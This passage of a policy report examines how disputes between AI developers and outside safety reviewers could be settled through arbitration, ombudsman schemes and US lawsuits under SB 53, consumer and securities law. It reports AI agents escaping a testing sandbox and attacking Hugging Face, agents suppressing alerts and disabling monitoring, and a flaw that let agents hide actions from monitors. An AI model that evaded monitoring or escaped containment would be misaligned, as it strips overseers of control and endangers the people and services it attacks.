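| Both must take part, but either may reject the result | A settlement, or a decision that binds once both accept it | The developer rejects the decision. A court case may follow if someone has a legal claim; otherwise nobody resolves the dispute |

The parties can settle under any of these rules, but the terms depend on what would happen if they didn't. If the reviewer can insist on arbitration and has a strong case, the developer might offer to change "very low" to "low" before the hearing. If the developer can decline arbitration, the reviewer has much less to bargain with.

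Contracts are often unclear about whether one party can force the other into an optional last stage. In *Anzen v Hermes One* (2016), a company's shareholders had agreed that any party "may" submit a dispute to binding arbitration. One of them went to court instead, arguing that the clause didn't prevent this unless someone had already started an arbitration. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that the other side could still insist on arbitration. A developer that wants the right to refuse the last stage should therefore state in the contract that both parties must consent to it at the time.

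### When a party expecting to lose will agree

A developer that expects to lose will normally decline an arbitration that needs its consent. In the hypothetical case, the developer can release the model if nobody decides the dispute, so a decision could only leave it worse off.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer thinks it has a 70% chance of losing, that losing would cost it $40 million in delayed sales, that winning would be worth $10 million in customers' confidence, and that the arbitration would cost $1 million. Its expected cost is 0.7 × 40 + 1 − 0.3 × 10, or $26 million, so it should agree only if refusing would cost more than that. If its chance of losing were 10%, it would have an expected gain of $4 million and would agree even if refusing cost nothing.

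If arbitration were optional, developers would mostly agree to it when they expected to win. If they then won nine out of ten cases, we could infer little from that about the safety claims that never reached an arbitrator.

Refusing arbitration can have drawbacks, though. If the reviewer is free to publish, the developer may prefer to argue in private. Arbitration can also be quick, which would appeal to a company about to go public with an unresolved dispute about its main product. (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, mentions possible stock-market listings in explaining why AI companies guard their secrets so closely.) And a developer may prefer an arbitrator to a lawsuit in which it would have to hand over internal documents and perhaps face a jury.

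Consent is much easier to get before a dispute, when neither side knows which of them will want to refuse. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to their expert panel before OpenAI had declared AGI. A reviewer would want a similar promise in advance but currently has little to offer in return, since developers choose their reviewers and can probably find one that doesn't ask for it.

### What the parties give up

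Once two parties have agreed to binding arbitration, American courts usually hold them to it. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, if the reviewer sues over a dispute that the agreement covers, the developer can ask the court to pause the case until the arbitrator has decided the dispute. The Act's grounds for setting aside an award are narrow and don't include an ordinary mistake by the arbitrator.

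The parties in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) tried to secure broader court review of an arbitration award than the Federal Arbitration Act provides. Hall Street owned a factory site in Oregon where tests had found a toxic solvent in the well water, and it wanted its former tenant, the toymaker Mattel, to pay for the clean-up. They agreed to arbitrate on condition that a judge could overturn the award for legal errors or for factual findings without substantial evidence. The arbitrator sided with Mattel, but the judge found a legal error and threw out the award. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the parties could not add grounds for review to those in the Act. It left open whether state law might allow broader review, and the highest courts of California and Texas have since allowed such clauses under their states' arbitration laws.

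If an arbitrator misunderstood how a test for deceptive behaviour worked and wrongly found that the evidence supported "very low", the reviewer would normally have to accept the result. The parties could instead agree to allow an appeal to a second group of arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association has had rules for this since 2013, which allow appeals for serious legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact. An appeal would take longer than two weeks.

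An arbitration agreement binds only the people who made it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate disputes with the restaurant chain did not stop a federal agency from suing over how the chain had treated him. A developer could similarly win an arbitration against its reviewer and still face a regulator that thinks the reviewer was right.

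American courts also run a milder form of arbitration, in which a judge sends an existing lawsuit to an arbitrator. In the federal version, any party has 30 days after the award to demand a new trial, and the judge who may hear that trial normally doesn't learn what the arbitrator decided. If nobody does, the award becomes the court's judgment. Some federal district courts and states require this arbitration for smaller claims, but the parties can still reject the result.

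In Arizona, a party that rejects an arbitration award and demands a new trial generally has to pay the other side's costs and lawyers' fees unless it does at least 23% better than the award. A contract for AI review could similarly make a developer pay for both stages if it rejects a second reviewer's opinion and then loses before an arbitrator. The new trial would be harder to copy because it requires a claim that a court will hear, and a disagreement about whether a risk is "low" or "very low" may not be one.

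### A decision only the customer can reject

British law lets the customer, but not the firm, reject an ombudsman's final decision on a financial complaint. A customer who has already complained to a bank, insurer or other financial firm can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the firm has to take part. The service received more than 300,000 new complaints in the year to March 2025. An investigator first suggests an answer. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision based on what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances.

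If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision by the deadline, it binds both the firm and the customer, and a court can enforce it. If the customer rejects it or doesn't reply, neither side has to follow it and the customer can still sue. Accepting can prevent the customer from suing for more. In *Clark v In Focus* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a couple who had accepted an award of up to £100,000, then the most the ombudsman could order, could not sue for the rest of a much larger loss.

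In the invented case, this arrangement would bind only the developer, and it is hard to see why a developer would volunteer for it. Financial firms are in the ombudsman scheme because Parliament imposed it on them. The two cases also differ in who could accept the outcome. The ombudsman deals mainly with losses that have already happened to a particular customer, who can reasonably decide whether the compensation is enough. Nobody is in that position for a catastrophe that hasn't happened and could affect everyone. If the reviewer made the choice, it would be deciding whether to accept an answer to its own complaint on behalf of people who had never appointed it.

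### Social media disputes in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with an online platform to any dispute body that a national regulator has certified, whether the platform removed a post or left up one the user reported. *Article 21* requires the platform to "engage, in good faith" with that body, but the body's decision does not bind the platform, as DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains.

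One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for potentially harmful posts they had left up. The centre received nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first. These numbers don't prove that platforms get most of their decisions wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest. They also don't show how often platforms reversed their decisions after the centre disagreed.

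The centre could not always review the content. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube supplied none between November 2024 and August 2025, and that the centre could decide only 29 of the 343 eligible disputes about YouTube (about 8%). A company can therefore obstruct a compulsory process by withholding evidence, even when the result would not have bound it. Tar's (2026) *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* reports that the European Commission has since begun a study of the system, which includes platforms' data-sharing and whether outcomes can be enforced across borders.

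Few users take a dispute to an outside body. According to Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe. Other counts are higher. User Rights, one of these bodies, analysed 8,749 proceedings in its first report, according to the event page for *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*. Maynard, on a personal blog, counted 14,989 disputes across the largest platforms in half a year, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The totals probably differ because some cover submissions and others cover cases examined, but all are small compared with the number of internal complaints. Hughes (2026),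 who runs Appeals Centre Europe and so has an interest in its success, calls the system a "sleeping giant" with enormous potential.

An AI reviewer couldn't expect pressure to build slowly in the same way. Outsiders can compare platforms across thousands of small disputes and see which ones don't cooperate, but a reviewer might have two or three serious disputes with a developer in a year. Platforms can also restore a wrongly removed post in seconds, while a developer can't do much about a model it released too early if people have already used it to cause harm. The YouTube lesson is probably the most useful for AI, since Apollo and OpenAI were also arguing over access to evidence.

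### Trade appeals that nobody can hear

At the World Trade Organization, a government that loses a dispute can avoid a final decision by appealing to a body that no longer works. A panel hears the case first, and the losing government can still appeal to the Appellate Body. That body needs three members to hear an appeal and has had too few since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. The WTO can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the losing government can appeal "into the void" and keep the measure the panel found unlawful. The United States did this in January 2023, after four panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. By 2025, roughly 30 appeals were waiting.

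The EU, China and other WTO members agreed on a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promised one another in advance to send appeals to arbitrators and to follow their rulings. More than 50 members had joined by mid-2025, counting each EU country separately, but the United States and India had not.

The arrangement has produced few awards, but one shows the value of agreeing to arbitration before the panel rules. The EU had complained about Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad, and in 2025 a panel mostly sided with China. China then had little to gain from an appeal and would have had good reason to refuse if arbitration had still required its consent. But it had already committed itself, and in July the arbitrators reversed part of the panel's decision in the EU's favour.

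The EU has also given countries a stronger reason to accept arbitration. Since 2021, an EU law has let it impose trade restrictions on a country that loses a WTO dispute to it, appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body and refuses to arbitrate.

Governments accept such promises partly because each expects to be the complainant in some cases and the defendant in others. An AI developer is always the one under review, so it gets much less from a rule that makes losers comply. Reviewers also can't threaten tariffs. But AI review could easily fail the way the Appellate Body did, because a developer that has agreed to arbitrate could hold up the appointment of an arbitrator. The contract should name someone else to make the appointment if the parties don't.

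### Factory safety in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Accord is closer in subject to AI review because it gave outsiders a way to enforce safety inspectors' findings. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, international clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord, a five-year agreement under which independent engineers would inspect the brands' suppliers. The brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs and help ensure that the suppliers could afford them. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

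A union that thought a brand was not doing its part could complain to a committee of brands and unions and, if still dissatisfied, insist on binding arbitration. The brand's home courts could enforce the award. Unions brought two such cases in 2016, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both were settled before the tribunal ruled on whether the brands had broken the agreement. In the second case, settled in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

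The tribunal published some of its procedural rulings but kept the two brands' names confidential, so shoppers and investors couldn't hold the result against either company. Brands and unions have since replaced the Accord with agreements that keep binding arbitration.

The national contact points of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are the non-binding alternative. More than 50 governments have set up these offices to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain that a company has breached the guidelines, and the office can offer mediation, which the company can decline. The office then publishes a statement, often with recommendations, but can't award compensation.

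One of these complaints arose from the same disaster. In 2016 the Danish contact point found that PWT Group, a clothing company, had failed to check properly on a supplier in Rana Plaza. It named the company and made recommendations but did not require PWT to pay anybody. Refusing mediation can have consequences too. In 2015 the Canadian contact point criticised China Gold, a mining company, for not taking part in a case about a mine in Tibet, and said its refusal would count against it if it asked the government for help with its business abroad.

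In these examples, arbitration secured money for repairs without naming the brands, while the contact point named a company but secured no money. These cases are too few to show which process changes companies' behaviour more. The second brand would probably have paid less, or nothing, if it could have declined the arbitration.

The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. An engineer can see that a fire door is missing, and building codes specify where it should be. No similar code exists for the reliability of a test for deceptive behaviour. The unions also represented the workers who might die, and they signed the Accord after more than a thousand deaths had made it hard for the brands to refuse. Reviewers of AI negotiate without comparable pressure, and the company whose claim they are checking owns the evidence they need.

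### Which AI disputes an arbitrator could settle

Arbitration is most promising for disputes over redactions. In the earlier example, Transluce wants to publish a table of test results and OpenAI wants to remove it. A retired judge with a technical adviser, both sworn to secrecy, could read the full report in a day and decide whether the table falls within the categories the contract protects. The judge could also order a compromise, such as publishing the failure rate without the individual tests, if the contract allowed it.

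A badly drafted contract would leave an arbitrator with nothing to decide. The Indian Express reports that Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An arbitrator would probably have to uphold every refusal under such a clause, unless the contract also says that the company may not withhold consent unreasonably. METR's terms with Anthropic, which list narrow categories, would give an arbitrator much more to decide.

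Attestation is harder. If OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account in the earlier Apollo example, an arbitrator could decide whether OpenAI had first checked its records honestly, provided the contract required that check. The Federal Arbitration Act also lets arbitrators summon witnesses and documents, so they might be able to question an engineer whom Apollo could not interview freely. But they would have to give OpenAI a fair chance to answer, and OpenAI would struggle to answer an anonymous account of an unspecified incident. An engineer who wanted to stay anonymous might be better off if the arbitrator ordered a search of the monitoring records and left out the testimony.

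For purely technical questions, a second reviewer or an expert determination would be enough. The Straits Times reported that after METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. One of the flaws they had found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Anyone competent with access to the system could retry the exploit and report whether it still worked.

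The parties should probably not ask an arbitrator to decide whether a model's risk is "very low". Experts can disagree about that after seeing the same evidence, and an award would settle only whose opinion counted under the contract. The parties could ask a narrower question, such as whether the developer's tests catch nine in ten deliberately deceptive models. A sensible tribunal would have two testing specialists, one chosen by each side, and a lawyer chosen by a neutral body. Its award would apply only to the version of the model it examined.

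| Dispute | What the arbitrator would decide | What the public could learn without seeing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Whether the contract protects the material | How many redactions the arbitrator upheld, and in which categories |
| Attestation | Whether the developer checked honestly and had a permitted reason to decline | Whether the developer had kept to the procedure, though perhaps not what happened |
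| Risk level | Whether the evidence meets a standard fixed in advance | The standard, the result and the version of the model |

The public would learn what the arbitrator decided only if the contract allowed it. Arbitration is usually private, and many contracts and arbitration rules also require the parties to keep the award secret. A developer that lost could then change its rating without explanation. If the confidentiality terms allowed it, a developer that won could announce that an independent arbitrator had supported it, without saying how narrow the question had been.

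Enforcing an award in court often means filing it there, and American judges don't always agree to keep such filings sealed, so a losing developer has a good reason to comply at once. The reviewer would get what it asked for, but customers who had relied on the old rating might never find out that anyone had disputed it.

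## What courts can do with a disputed safety claim

If an arbitrator has already decided a dispute between a developer and a reviewer, a court will reopen it only on narrow grounds. Otherwise, someone may be able to sue. The court will consider whether the developer made a false or misleading statement, breached a duty, or harmed somebody, but it will rarely consider whether the model is safe enough. In the invented case of the disputed rating, a judge could find, without working out how high the risk was, that the developer misled people by calling it "very low".

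American law offers several grounds for a lawsuit.

| Legal ground | Who may sue | What they must prove | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General | A large developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or did not follow its own framework | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
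| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | An end to the practice; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | An injunction and the return of money; in public cases, up to $2,500 per violation |
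| Federal securities law | Investors who bought or sold shares; the Securities and Exchange Commission | A statement to investors was materially false or misleading; for fraud, also intent or recklessness | Damages; penalties in the Commission's own cases |
| Negligence | People the developer harmed | The developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm | Damages |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities; private people with a special injury | The developer unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | An end to the nuisance |

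If a developer ignores a reviewer's finding, the reviewer usually can't sue on any of these grounds, although it could sue if the developer broke its contract with the reviewer.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, deals with safety claims most directly. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do.

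Under California's SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*). Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company subject to these penalties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

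The same round of amendments introduced an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so a sincere but careless claim isn't protected. The exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, with no exception for honest mistakes. A developer that misread its framework might therefore have a defence for saying that it had complied, but still owe a penalty for failing to comply.

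Hardly anyone can sue over a broken promise in a published safety policy. In California the Attorney General now can, at least if the promise is in the framework that the company publishes under SB 53, which may be a different document from its voluntary policy.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026, and the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch to be treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from acting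 deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had given this reading in the model's system card. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

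A court could settle the argument about wording fairly easily, because judges routinely interpret disputed texts. In contract cases they can resolve an ambiguity against the drafter, though it is unclear whether they would do so with a safety framework. OpenAI's timing doesn't help its case, since it published its clarification with the model instead of amending the framework first. The argument about autonomy would be much harder to settle, because a judge would lack the same measurement OpenAI lacked and would probably have to choose between experts.

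The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no authority appears to have publicly decided whether OpenAI broke the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. If OpenAI had always intended its reading of the framework, it could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the launch.

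### Consumer-protection law

The FTC doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim *before* they make it. The reviewer in the invented case asked much the same question an FTC lawyer would, and found that the developer's evidence did not support its "very low" rating. The developer would not have a complete defence even if the risk later turned out to be very low.

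In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR accepted the "very low" rating but not the evidence for it. The review would therefore be of little help to someone who had to prove the rating false, but much more useful to someone who had to show that Anthropic lacked a reasonable basis for it in February. Anthropic could still reply that it had other evidence or that METR's standard was too high.

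The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is easier with an advertisement than with a technical report that few customers read. Refunds are usually harder for the agency to get than they once were, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that its main power to seek injunctions doesn't cover them.

State laws often go further. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times the figure in California's Unfair Competition Law.

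California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the business practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice. That ruling may matter to four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for an injunction but no damages.

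In their introduction, the nonprofits largely accept the companies' warnings about danger. They quote the warnings at length and add that, unfortunately, the companies "are not wrong". The quotations include Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict.

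### Securities law

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can recover damages under the Securities Act of 1933 if the company's registration statement was materially false or misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made at other times, they normally have to prove fraud, which requires intent or recklessness, and show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. In California, a corporation can also owe a penalty of up to $1 million if it knows that an officer published a materially false statement to inflate its share price and fails to report this, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 2207*.

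A safety rating is largely an opinion, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it is wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. The Court gave the example of a company that calls its conduct lawful while knowing that the federal government thinks the opposite.

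Suppose the developer in the invented case is selling shares and writes "we believe the risk is very low" without mentioning the reviewer's finding. Investors could argue that the developer left out this sort of fact. They might lose, because the Court added that investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion, and one critical review alongside five favourable ones may not need a mention.

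Investors have a weaker case against a developer when the reviewer has published its findings. They can't easily complain that the company hid a finding they could have read on the reviewer's website, and in a fraud case the company can argue that the share price already reflected it. A developer takes a much bigger legal risk if it suppresses a critical review and then reassures investors.

### Negligence

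A negligence case starts from an injury and does not require the developer to have made a false safety claim, or any safety claim. An earlier warning can help show that the developer should have foreseen the harm and taken more care.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI that involves one such warning. The plaintiff, using the name Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't follow up or restrict his account. A reviewer's report could serve as a similar warning if someone was hurt because of a weakness the reviewer had pointed out. A plaintiff would still have to show that fixing the weakness would have prevented the injury, which could be difficult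 if the weakness was in a safety test.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", the theory that someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care. A developer that publicly promised to monitor its agents, and did so badly, might be liable on this theory to someone who was physically harmed because they relied on the promise, but not to someone who only read it and felt reassured.

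### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over the summer's AI cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. SB 53 is not among the statutes in its title.

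SB 53 would not have applied easily to the July attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

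The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it. OpenAI had assured people that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. A reviewer could have checked this kind of compliance claim. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged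 Safety Failures* (2026).

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the total is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had discovered. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later in which OpenAI found more capable models harder to supervise.

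Outside reviewers play a less obvious part. In its introduction, the state credits "third parties" with identifying some of the attacks but doesn't name them. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also says about 1,200 agents were on a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures match the ones METR's investigators published in August, but OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the state could have used either. OpenAI has been more open about relying on outside review. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by pointing out that the company had commissioned and published an independent report on the incident.

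California is seeking an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, the return of money gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once would make it $400,000 for the two defendants combined, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court can count misleading communications instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

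The injunction could affect OpenAI more than the money would. According to Reuters, Bonta wants the court to make sure OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. A judge who granted this would have to specify what safe testing involves, and would come much closer than courts usually do to deciding whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation and answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

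### How a review becomes evidence

Suppose the reviewer in the invented case sends its finding to the developer two weeks before the launch. The developer launches on time, keeps the words "very low" and doesn't mention the objection. A year later the model has caused serious harm, and the Attorney General and several victims sue.

The review shows that the developer knew about the possible flaw in its tests, which helps victims argue that the harm was foreseeable, though it doesn't prove that the reviewer was right. Even a letter that the developer has no duty to obey can have this effect. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They said the company had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also told it to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could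 show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If OpenAI's agents escaped from a similar environment next year, the company would struggle to argue that it hadn't been warned.

The review also makes it harder for the developer to use the good-faith exception in SB 53. The developer would have to explain why it was reasonable to keep an unqualified "very low" after a competent reviewer had identified the flaw. It may have a good answer, such as a second set of tests or another expert who disagreed. That answer would be much stronger if the developer had written down its reasons at the time than if its lawyers supplied them afterwards, so it has some reason to answer a critical review even if nobody requires it to.

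A court should judge a statement by what the developer knew when making it. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report came too late to affect what Anthropic knew in February. But after METR pointed out the missing survey answer, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that repeating its claim about all 16 participants was reasonable. It could still have argued that one answer was not material.

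A reviewer can also supply evidence that a literally true statement misleads, as METR arguably did when it compared the phrase "less than double" in Anthropic's public August report with the private estimate. The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic broke any law. Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and it let METR publish the comparison, which would be strong evidence of good faith.

### Getting a review into court

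The hearsay rule generally keeps a critical review out of evidence if a lawyer offers it to prove that the developer's tests were flawed, because the reviewer wrote it outside court. The rule doesn't apply if the lawyer offers the review only to show that the developer had received a warning. To prove the flaw itself, the lawyer would normally need the reviewer or another expert to testify, and the judge would first consider whether that witness's methods were reliable enough. The developer's lawyers would then cross-examine the witness about the reviewer's own caveats. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, would have to defend their reliance on AI agents.

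Once a case is under way, a court can usually order a developer to hand over a review covered by a confidentiality agreement and forbid the other side to publish it. Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission a report so that they can claim legal privilege, but this doesn't always work. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One claimed privilege over an outside security firm's report, but a federal court ordered the bank to produce it because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

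Secrecy is a bigger obstacle before a case begins than after. Plaintiffs have to describe what the developer did wrong before they can demand its documents, and in federal securities cases they normally can't demand them until a judge has refused to dismiss the claim. Someone who had read only the public summary of METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's monitoring might not know enough to file a complaint. The Attorney General can issue a subpoena before suing, but California says even that produced very little from OpenAI.

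Standing is a particular problem when the disputed claim is about catastrophic risk. If a developer understates the chance of a catastrophe and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the public has been exposed to a risk but hasn't lost anything a court can measure. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone does not give someone standing to sue for damages in federal court. Lawsuits would therefore have to come mainly from public authorities, which have many other cases to bring and may have political reasons to avoid this one.

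Courts are also slow compared with AI developers. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial could be years away. A judge can issue a temporary injunction within days, but the plaintiff generally has to show it will probably win, which is hard to do in the two weeks before a launch when the experts disagree about the evidence.

### Vaguer claims and fewer disclosures

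Developers can protect themselves by making vaguer claims. Courts treat general boasts as puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "We take safety seriously" is puffery, whereas "our tests catch nine in ten deceptive models" is a factual claim that an outsider can check and a court can find false. After the Midas Project's complaint, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to remove firm commitments from its framework and describe its risks as "appropriately managed". The good-faith exception was presumably meant to reduce this pressure, since it protects a developer that gives a specific estimate on reasonable grounds and turns out to be wrong. But the developer might have to go through an investigation and a lawsuit to show that the exception applies, and it could avoid both by never giving the estimate.

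The same pressure applies to disclosures. California built much of its case on what OpenAI had admitted, and the nonprofits quote the companies' warnings against them. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had broken out of containment, and that the others' silence didn't mean they had nothing to report. Meta disclosed a breakout soon afterwards. A company that monitored its agents less closely and invited fewer reviewers would have fewer incidents to admit and fewer warnings for a plaintiff to find.

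## Laws that attach consequences to a review

A court can penalise a misleading safety claim even if nobody reviewed it. Some newer laws require a developer to hire a reviewer, specify what the reviewer must report, or let a public authority act on the findings. In the table, "AI Office" refers to the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

| | Illinois | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
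|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a review | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Apparently nobody; the laws set rules for reviews and reviewers | Nobody | Developers that sign a voluntary code, with exceptions; any developer whose model the Commission decides to evaluate |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations |
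| Who receives the findings | The public and two state authorities, with redactions | Unclear | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | The AI Office |
| What an adverse finding triggers | Nothing automatic | Unclear | Nothing | Nothing automatic, but the Commission may investigate |
| Who can order a change | Nobody under the Act; the Attorney General can seek penalties | Apparently nobody | Nobody under the Act; the Attorney General can seek penalties | The Commission |

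### The annual audit in Illinois

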